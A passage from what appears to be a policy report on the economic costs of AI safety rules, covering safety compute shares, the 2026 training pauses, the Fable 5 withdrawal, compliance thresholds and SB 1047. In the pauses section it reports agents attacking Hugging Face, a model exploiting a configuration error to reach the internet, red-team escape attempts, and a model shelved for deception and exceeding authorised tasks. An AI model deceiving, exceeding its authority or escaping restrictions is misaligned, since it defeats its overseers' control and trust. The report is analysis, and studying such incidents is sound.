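Safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8%. Customers lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of its value, because the first units taken are the least valuable. If these shares stay constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

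It falls further, to 51%, if the developer does more of the safety work early. Safety's share of compute then starts at over a third and returns to 5% halfway through the capability gains. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less from early cuts, because the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips.

At Anthropic's yearly rate of $17.9 billion, the extra 9.8 percentage points in the constant version would be worth about $1.75 billion of computing. Gan's model contains no prices, so it does not show how much revenue the developer would lose.

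### How far the results depend on assumptions

The 18-month period and the 75% probability come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the initial shares. All of these are assumptions about a future developer. The initial safety share may be too high, since it is 9% of the compute used for safety and capability research combined, and Anthropic's estimate for one week was 6%.

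Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The policy's reduction from 75% to 51% therefore depends on a prior judgement that safety research works well. If the probability starts at 25%, the policy reduces it to 14%. In both cases, the policy cuts H by about half.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger from the final models continues afterwards and fades only as safety knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe is nearly 100% at full speed and still 99% under a constant rule with the same 11.5% limit.

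It is equally uncertain whether capability research or customers should give up the compute. If the value of service rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, research should contribute even if customers can use all the freed chips. If value rises more nearly in proportion to compute, customers should provide all the extra safety compute even if they cannot use those chips later. A larger limit on lost services shifts the answer toward research, because each further cut hurts customers more. Above about 30%, taking the next unit of safety compute from research sacrifices less value in both cases.

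Gan applies the result to Anthropic's accounts, where at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. Extra safety compute is cheaper to take from capability research when research's share exceeds 64%, so Gan recommends taking it from there. But the 73% includes free users and internal work, so research's share could be below 64%. The equivalent minimum for 2025 was 62%, just below the 64% threshold.

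The difficulty of separating safety from capability work also affects the model. Gan tested rules that a regulator would have to fix before knowing how safety research works. At the 11.5% limit, not knowing this raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points, compared with the best choice under full information, if safety work does not also advance capability. If it does, and customers can use the freed chips, the increase can reach 5.9 points. Safety work that advances capability also brings better services sooner, so an informed regulator could have required more of it within the same limit.

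## What delays and pauses cost

A two-week delay can cost a large frontier developer more than it would spend in a year on the paperwork, testing and audits that a law requires, because its revenue is growing so quickly. But the safety laws now in force rarely require a delay. The best evidence of what delays cost comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model.

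A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately, but its researchers can usually keep using the model and training the next one. If it pauses training instead, it keeps earning money from its existing models and loses sales months later, when its next model is late.

### When a duty causes delay

A required test delays a release only if it takes longer than the testing the developer would have done anyway. If a developer would have tested for one week and the law requires tests that take four, the law adds three weeks, or less if the developer can start testing before training ends. The EU Code can cause such a delay because signatories must finish their risk assessment before release. In the American states, any such delay would come from testing a developer has promised in its own framework.

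A regulator that can block a model could cause a longer delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask providers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine those that refuse. None of the state laws requires a regulator's approval before release.

A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk could cause the longest delays, because a developer may not know whether or when it can fix the problem. New York dropped its ban in the 2026 amendments, so the nearest equivalent is the EU Code's rule that signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

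The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it asked developers to give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The government cannot approve or block a launch under the order, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is therefore unclear how far the 30 days overlap with a developer's own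 tests, and so whether the review causes any delay.

### How long developers test

Developers rarely publish how long they test a model, and competition seems to have shortened the time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but gave some testers of a later model, o3, less than a week. People familiar with the testing told the newspaper that the cause was pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient, which could explain part of the change. The delay from a law requiring six months of testing would cost developers far more today than when GPT-4 came out, because they now release models more often and earn much more from them.

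Government testing of AI models has become routine, but there is no public record of how long the tests take. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 assessments, and five leading American developers now give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Anthropic offered Mythos to selected organisations from April 2026, and on 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with added safeguards. A staged release costs less than a full delay because some customers are already using the model, and the developer learns from them while it works on safeguards.

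### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at tasks. The pause followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. At the time of the announcement, the company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and still began releasing a flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, though outsiders cannot tell whether the pause delayed it.

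The next pause was wider. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with external tools. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to OpenAI as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed without internet access. OpenAI therefore used the lost time for repairs it would have had to make eventually, and some of them also protected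 other companies that use the same software.

On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to exceed the tasks it was authorised to perform. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI has not published the model's training cost. It may recover some of that money by reusing the research in a later version. By late October, Mowshowitz was already waiting for GPT-6.2.

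Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, so other training could continue. Anthropic did not say how much computing the pause affected or whether it delayed a model.

None of these pauses has a measurable effect on revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.96 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), after more than doubling in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) leaves open why growth slowed and raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz points to customers' dislike of several Claude models,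 concerns about Fable's data retention, and competition from GPT-6 Astra. Neither source attributes the slowdown to the pause, and a training pause that began in summer would mostly affect later quarters.

OpenAI may have helped Anthropic by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose by $10 billion in October, when OpenAI had planned to release the model, after rising by about $3 billion a month in August and September. But Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September and Mowshowitz considered the best model available, could explain the whole increase.

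These pauses probably cost less than compulsory ones of the same length would, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when, and could keep their most valuable work going. A legal order might instead come just before a major release.

### The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The government order against Anthropic is closer to that case. On 12 June, three days after the public release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company could not separate permitted from forbidden users and disabled both models worldwide. aicentral's *Grounded* reports that Anthropic's other models stayed available and that error messages directed users to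 Opus 4.8. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safeguard.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and during the suspension:

| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion |
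| Value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Value 90 days after listing, low case | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing by 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |

The median value rose because SpaceX had listed at a high price. FutureSearch does not attribute the rise to the order. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, could keep running on older models, so FutureSearch expected little lasting harm to revenue. After the order ended, FutureSearch raised its low case for Anthropic's value to about $720 billion.

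These are one forecaster's judgements, and the revenue forecast was probably too low, since Anthropic's revenue rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October. The judgements still suggest that a short suspension raises the risk of a bad outcome more than it changes the expected outcome. Anthropic listed in November at a value above $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Investors might have paid more without the year's interruptions, but these did not prevent a very large listing.

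Fortune (2026) reported that after the order, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, apparently to avoid another suspension. A company can find it hard to refuse a voluntary review when the same government can withdraw its model under another law.

### An upper bound for a two-week delay

Suppose a delay moves a developer's whole revenue curve later, so that on every date it earns what it would otherwise have earned two weeks before. Over any period, it misses two weeks of revenue at the final, higher rate and gets two extra weeks at the starting rate. The loss is therefore approximately:

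loss = length of delay in years × (yearly revenue rate at the end − rate at the start)

Anthropic said its rate had passed $47 billion in May 2026, and Reuters reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The loss from a two-week delay over that period is:

2/52 × ($65 billion − $47 billion) ≈ $0.7 billion

The July figure comes from one unnamed source, but it is plausible. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, which is between the July figure and the $71 billion that Anthropic reported for 30 September. Annualized figures like these usually multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison 2026), so an unusually good month inflates them.

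The same formula gives larger losses over longer periods, using only figures from Anthropic:

| Period | Rise in yearly rate | Loss from a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2026 | $47 billion to $81 billion | $1.3 billion |
| End of 2025 to September 2026 | $9 billion to $71 billion | $2.4 billion |
| End of 2025 to October 2026 | $9 billion to $81 billion | $2.8 billion |

The $2.4 billion loss is 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losses grow with the length of the period because the formula assumes the developer never makes up the lost time.

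The real loss from delaying one model is probably much smaller, mainly because older models keep selling. Anthropic's revenue rate rose by $18 billion between May and July even though Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Much of a developer's growth comes from new customers and existing ones using more of the models they already have. If a tenth of the growth depended on the delayed model, a two-week delay would cost $70 million.

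A developer that pauses training can also use the chips for other work. Anthropic manages its computing as one pool, and it said in its filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity, as Gan notes. It could therefore use chips freed from training to serve paying customers, although it warned that some of its leased equipment might not suit its needs if those needs changed. If every chip it used for training, research and internal work stood idle for two weeks, the unused computing would cost about $450 million at the minimum rate for the first half of 2026.

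New safeguards may cost more than the pause used to introduce them. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. At that rate, a year of monitoring would use as much computing as the models use in about ten weeks, which is five times the length of a two-week pause.

The $0.7 billion figure also omits some losses. Customers who switch to a rival during a delay may not come back, and losing 1% of an $81 billion revenue rate would cost $810 million a year. During the Fable suspension, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries. A delay could cost still more if AI systems soon do most AI research, because the first developer to reach that point could keep extending its lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve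 this kind of self-improvement. If that is right, a few months' revenue is a poor measure of what a delay costs.

### Delay compared with other compliance costs

A two-week delay costs $0.7 billion, or about $49 million a day. The table shows how long a delay would have to be to cost as much as the other duties.

| Duty | Cost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| First-year paperwork for the original RAISE bill, highest estimate | $1.1 million | about half an hour |
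| Yearly audit, high estimate | $12.6 million | about 6 hours |
| Testing one model, high estimate | $18 million | about 9 hours |
| Testing ten models, high estimate | $153 million | about 3 days |

Even if the true cost of delay is a tenth of this, one day of delay would still cost more than four times the highest paperwork estimate. For a large developer, a law's effect on release dates can therefore matter far more than the number of reports it requires. A regulator could save a developer money by letting its reviews overlap with the developer's own tests, even if the overlap required more staff. By the same formula, a full 30-day federal review that began only after those tests would cost Anthropic up to $1.5 billion.

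### Delays that apply to every developer

A developer loses less when its competitors face the same delay. In an example with invented figures, a developer that delays alone loses $700 million in sales, because customers spend $500 million on rivals' newer models and postpone spending the other $200 million. If every developer delays by two weeks, no rival has a newer model to sell, so each loses about $200 million. The order against Fable 5 applied to one company, so it was the more expensive kind of delay.

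Equal delays cost some companies more than others. A developer that has just released a model loses little, while one about to release loses sales immediately and may stay behind its competitors for longer. The saving from delaying every company equally is also smaller if close foreign competitors are free to release.

Customers lose out from a pause even when no developer falls behind another. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a 12-month pause for safety research in which every later improvement reaches customers a year late.

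## How the burden falls on smaller and cheaper developers

A duty that costs every developer the same amount takes a larger share of a small budget than of a large one. Writing a first safety framework, or keeping a lawyer on call for incident reports, takes about as much work at a company with one model as at a company with ten. The table applies three yearly compliance costs to three developer budgets.

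| Yearly bill | $50 million budget | $300 million budget | $10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| $5 million | 10% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| $20 million | 40% | 6.7% | 0.2% |

The middle budget is roughly the size of MiniMax's or Z.ai's, although Epoch AI's figures cover only nine months of MiniMax's spending and six months of Z.ai's. If both kept spending at the same rate for a full year, the $20 million bill would be 4.8% of MiniMax's budget and 3.2% of Z.ai's.

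The 40% figure is unrealistic because few compliance costs are completely fixed. A developer with $50 million and one model doesn't need to test ten releases or host 15 auditors. It would spend about $2.5 million, or 5% of its budget, based on the low estimates for testing one model and for an audit, plus the highest first-year estimate for RAISE paperwork. A developer with a $10 billion budget would spend about $167 million, or 1.7%, based on the high estimates for testing ten models and for an audit, plus the same paperwork estimate. On these estimates, the small developer's share of budget spent on compliance is about three times the large developer's, rather than the 200 times it would be if costs were completely fixed.

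Lawmakers can also choose duties with lower fixed costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group convened by Governor Newsom, argues that reporting harmful incidents is comparatively cheap because companies pay only when an incident occurs, and that regulators can ask for less documentation when the harm is minor. It also argues that disclosure costs little when a company already produces the information for its own use. This saving helps a large developer with a written framework more than a small one that has nothing in writing.

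### Triggers based on compute, cost and revenue

Most frontier AI laws protect small developers with a threshold. The table compares four possible triggers.

| Trigger | Example | Effect of cheaper computing | Who might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | Law reaches cheaper models | Developers of capable models that need little training compute |
| Training cost | $100 million | Law misses more powerful models | Developers that count costs narrowly |
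| Company revenue | $500 million a year | No direct effect | Well-funded developers with few customers |
| Research spending | $1 billion a year | Law misses more powerful models | Developers that copy others cheaply |

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the most suitable measure available. Training compute also used to be a fair measure of a developer's wealth. When researchers proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, a run of that size cost roughly $100 million, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, so any company that crossed it had plenty of money. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls such thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

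That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year (an invented rate), a $100 million run would cost $34 million after three years and $17 million after five. Under the same law, a fixed $5 million compliance bill would rise from 5% of the run's cost to 15% and then 30%. Prices do not fall every year, though. H100 rental prices rose up to March 2026, which made a threshold run more expensive for a while.

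Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. The first it identified was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. One large company may release many models, so 200 models could come from far fewer developers. Much of the growth comes from rising investment in the largest runs, not from small companies passing the threshold.

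California's vetoed SB 1047 would have addressed this drift by covering a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation. A cost test exempts cheap training runs, but as computing prices fall, it can also exempt much more powerful models. With prices falling by 30% a year, $100 million would buy nearly three times as much computing after three years.

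Revenue, which the current state laws use as a floor, is easier to check than compute. Companies already keep audited accounts of their sales, whereas regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own compute figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But revenue can lag far behind capability. Had California's law been in force in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have exempted it from the full duties for the year. That year, the company spent $12.65 billion on its operations and released Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

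A definition that moves with the technology would avoid both kinds of drift. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. But a developer could not be sure of its status until it had trained and tested its model, and a rival's release could change that status.

### Regulating companies instead of models

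*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes replacing model-based triggers with company-based ones. Its sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative. At that threshold, a $20 million compliance bill would be at most 2% of a covered company's research budget. The law would not cover MiniMax or Z.ai, because their total spending is below $1 billion a year.

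Their first example against compute triggers is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Training compute is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed runs or the compute that other models use to generate training data, and two states could decide differently about the same model.

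A law that regulates whole companies instead of individual models could cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a developer failing to protect a secret training method or owning two models that are dangerous only in combination. It could also replace reports on each new model with disclosures at regular intervals and before any major decision that raises the risk. Nobody would then have to decide when an updated model counts as new, and minor releases would add little paperwork.

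Companies might try to split their research among several legal entities to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that any attempt would be obvious with so few frontier companies. But their definition depends on whether research aims at broad, human-like ability, so a company near the threshold would have a reason to describe its projects as narrower than they are.

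The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less, because, as Denain and Wu note, followers can skip much of the experimentation done at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based law might then be inadequate and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules because the most advanced systems would pose distinctive risks. This is a good reason to regulate large companies, but not to exempt everyone else.

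Ball and Ramakrishnan think combining model and company triggers, as the state laws do, could be a sensible intermediate step.

### DeepSeek and Mistral

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that this figure leaves out the cost of R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model whose output V3 learned to imitate, a method called distillation. A $1 million compliance bill would be at least 17% of the reported figure, which makes the company look too small to regulate, but the share would be lower if R1's cost were included. The paper's own definition of development also excludes salaries and hardware purchases.

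Experiments add to the compute cost of developing a model. Final training runs made up between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share were in the same range, a $6 million run would imply roughly $26 million to $63 million of R&D compute spending, and the $1 million bill would be about 2% to 4% of that.

Casper and colleagues would require developers to include teacher models and discarded versions when they calculate a model's cost and compute, and to itemise the results in a report that outsiders can audit. Developers could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that extra safety testing would not bring a model under the law. Casper and colleagues also recommend that the law cover any model that crosses either a cost threshold or a compute threshold, whereas SB 1047 required both. Requiring both protects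 more small developers but makes the law easier to evade.

The main issue in DeepSeek's case is that current laws probably don't cover it. V3 is not among the 33 models that Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it would probably have avoided both the EU's presumption of systemic risk and the American state thresholds. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that distillation is becoming standard practice among leading developers, and that compute rules often count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher.

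Mistral, a French developer, by contrast has models above the European threshold but well below the American one. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Mistral Large 2 about 2.1 × 10^25. At the European threshold there is no revenue floor, and The Future Society's figure for compliance costs is 7.6% of the rental price of a training run. If Mistral Large's actual compute was 10% lower than Epoch AI's estimate, which is labelled low-precision, the model would fall outside the presumption.

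### Companies that modify another firm's model

Many small companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider with legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

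A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the compute that trained the original usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the safety duties, including notifying the Commission, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Renting the compute for a third of a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $4.6 million, at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation. The Future Society's $1.07 million compliance figure for a model of that size would add 23%.

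If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, its limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that lowers the limit from about $46 million of computing to $4.6 million. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause companies that modify its model to come under the law after using less compute.

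The one-third rule keeps costs low for developers who modify other companies' models, but it may miss important changes. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built its o1 reasoning model from GPT-4o with less than 10% additional compute. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77%, up from GPT-4o's 48%, partly because it spends longer on each answer. A company that made a similar improvement to someone else's model could stay far below the one-third threshold.

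### Open-weight releases

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take back the copies or see how people use them. It therefore avoids the monitoring costs that OpenAI has, and it does not pay for the computing when others run its model.

Other duties become harder when a model's weights are open. The developer has to do more of its safety work before release, including testing what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. It may also learn of a serious incident only from the press. *The California Report* says that companies need to be equipped to monitor for an event before they can report it accurately, and it recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. For open-weight models, this would shift some of the reporting to people who can see the harm, at little cost to the developer. A law that required developers to monitor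 all later use would effectively ban open weights, because developers could not comply however much they spent.

Open weights also complicate compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues would let a company leave out the cost of open models that it obtained free from others, because anyone can build on the same models. They suggest an exception for models that the company itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, build on it and count only the cost of the later work.

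### Whether safety duties entrench the largest firms

Critics of AI regulation argue that fixed compliance costs protect the companies that can afford them, and start-ups made the same argument against SB 1047. This is plausible, but the revenue floor in the state laws mostly prevents it. A company that grows past the $500 million floor might take on $5 million of new costs, or 1% of its revenue, which is a weak reason to stop growing. The argument is stronger in the EU, where a developer like Mistral has the same safety duties as Google. Even there, computing costs are a much larger barrier to entry than compliance costs.

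The closest evidence comes from privacy law. Janßen and colleagues, cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, found that the EU's data protection regulation drove about a third of available apps from the Google Play store and cut the benefit to consumers in that market by about a third. Compliance costs can therefore drive out many products. But phone apps cost far less to build than frontier models, and a fall in the number of apps does not by itself show that the largest companies gained.

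Evidence that a safety law entrenched the largest firms would have to show that smaller developers left the market, sold themselves or failed to raise money more often after it took effect, and that this happened more among companies just above the law's threshold than just below it. The largest firms' market share would also have to rise by more than their lead in computing and talent can explain. California's duties began only in January 2026 and EU enforcement in August 2026, so such a pattern has had little time to appear.

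If developers were avoiding the thresholds, an unusual number of models would fall just below them. Public estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether this is happening. When Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025, it believed 22 models were below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out that they were above it. A model might also fall just below a threshold because of the size of the developer's cluster or budget. An internal plan showing that a company shrank a training run because of the law would be stronger evidence.

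Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies have an incentive to keep models just below a compute threshold, but they name no company that has done so. Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek's $6 million figure as an example of narrow accounting and do not claim that DeepSeek was trying to escape a law.

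## Claims that SB 1047 would deter development

The fullest public argument over whether safety duties would deter AI development took place in California in 2024, when the legislature considered State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because it never took effect, nobody can measure what it would have cost or know which projects it would have stopped. But the bill and many of the letters about it are public, so it is possible to estimate the cost of its duties and compare the predictions in those letters with the bill's text.

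### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, was released about six months after the legislature voted.

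Before training began, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers with significant resources;
- be able to shut the model down promptly;
- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, which set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.

SB 1047 required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight; or other harms of similar gravity. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and they could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical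 harm remained. The bill also required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have a third party audit them every year.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. It applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. That condition is much easier to meet than the definition of critical harm, since an injury to one person could be enough.

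| Cost of training compute | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $140 million (10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour) | $14 million | $42 million |
| $346 million (Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5) | $35 million | $104 million |

A court could also have awarded damages, punitive damages and lawyers' fees, or ordered the developer to stop what it was doing. A late incident report that harmed nobody would probably have led at most to a court order.

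### What the legislature had already removed

Legislators changed the bill substantially in August 2024, and several of the best-known objections address earlier versions. *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's close reading, lists the changes and credits many of them to Anthropic. The legislature dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, the threat of perjury charges over false certifications, and a rule on uniform pricing. It limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the standard courts already use in negligence cases.

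Some changes made the bill stricter. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June would have started third-party audits in 2028, two years later than the final bill. The August amendments also required developers to publish their protocols.

### Opponents, supporters and Anthropic

OpenAI objected mainly to regulation by a state. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies were better placed to manage weapons risks, and that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI's only specific complaint was that state bodies would enforce the safety protocols.

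Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that SB 1047 would require developers to meet "standards that don't exist" and would place unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the broadest case against the bill. It argued on 2 August that the duties were expensive, that vague terms would discourage development, and that start-ups would have to hire outside lawyers while large companies already had their own. Y Combinator, which also invests in start-ups, wrote an open letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

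Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that SB 1047 would harm small developers, open-source projects and universities. In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models, so liability for misuse would make them defensive. Li had a commercial as well as an academic interest, since her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

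Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of deep learning, supported the bill. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, Bengio (2024) called the compliance requirements "light" and close to what leading companies had already promised voluntarily. The Assembly committee, in its analysis, called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would create exorbitant costs for start-ups. It listed The Future Society among the bill's supporters, which is a reason to treat that group's low estimates of compliance costs with some care.

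In July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it could not support the bill without amendments, although it had found its own safety policy a "reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. On 21 August, after the legislature had adopted many of Anthropic's proposals, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. It now considered the compliance burden feasible for companies like itself, but still disliked the 72-hour deadline and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

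None of these statements by OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Li, Bengio, the Assembly committee or Anthropic includes an estimate of the cost of compliance in dollars or hours. Press accounts of the positions of Meta, the start-ups, Hinton and Wiener do not mention one. The closest is Anthropic's statement in its July letter that company leaders, including the chief executive, spent several months drafting and refining its policy. If ten people had spent half their time on this for four months, it would have cost about $870,000, at the $10,000 per person per week assumed earlier for testing staff.

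The objections fall into four kinds:

| Objection | Who made it | What the final bill changed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Andreessen Horowitz | Dropped the new regulator and the pricing rule, but kept testing and audits |
| Legal uncertainty | Andreessen Horowitz, Li, Meta | Dropped perjury and adopted "reasonable care", but kept damages and court orders |
| Harm to open models | Li, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta | Limited shutdown to copies the developer controls |
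| Departure from California | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Nothing specific |

### What the duties would have cost

The earlier ranges for paperwork, testing and audits can be applied to SB 1047. The paperwork figures come from the chatbots' estimates for New York's original RAISE bill, which, like SB 1047, required yearly audits and banned unreasonably risky releases.

| Duty | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
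| Paperwork in the first year | $0.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Testing one model | $1.0 million | $18 million |
| Yearly audit | $0.4 million | $12.6 million |
| **Total** | **$1.5 million** | **$32 million** |
| Share of a $100 million training run | 1.5% | 32% |
| Share of $1 billion of R&D compute | 0.15% | 3.2% |

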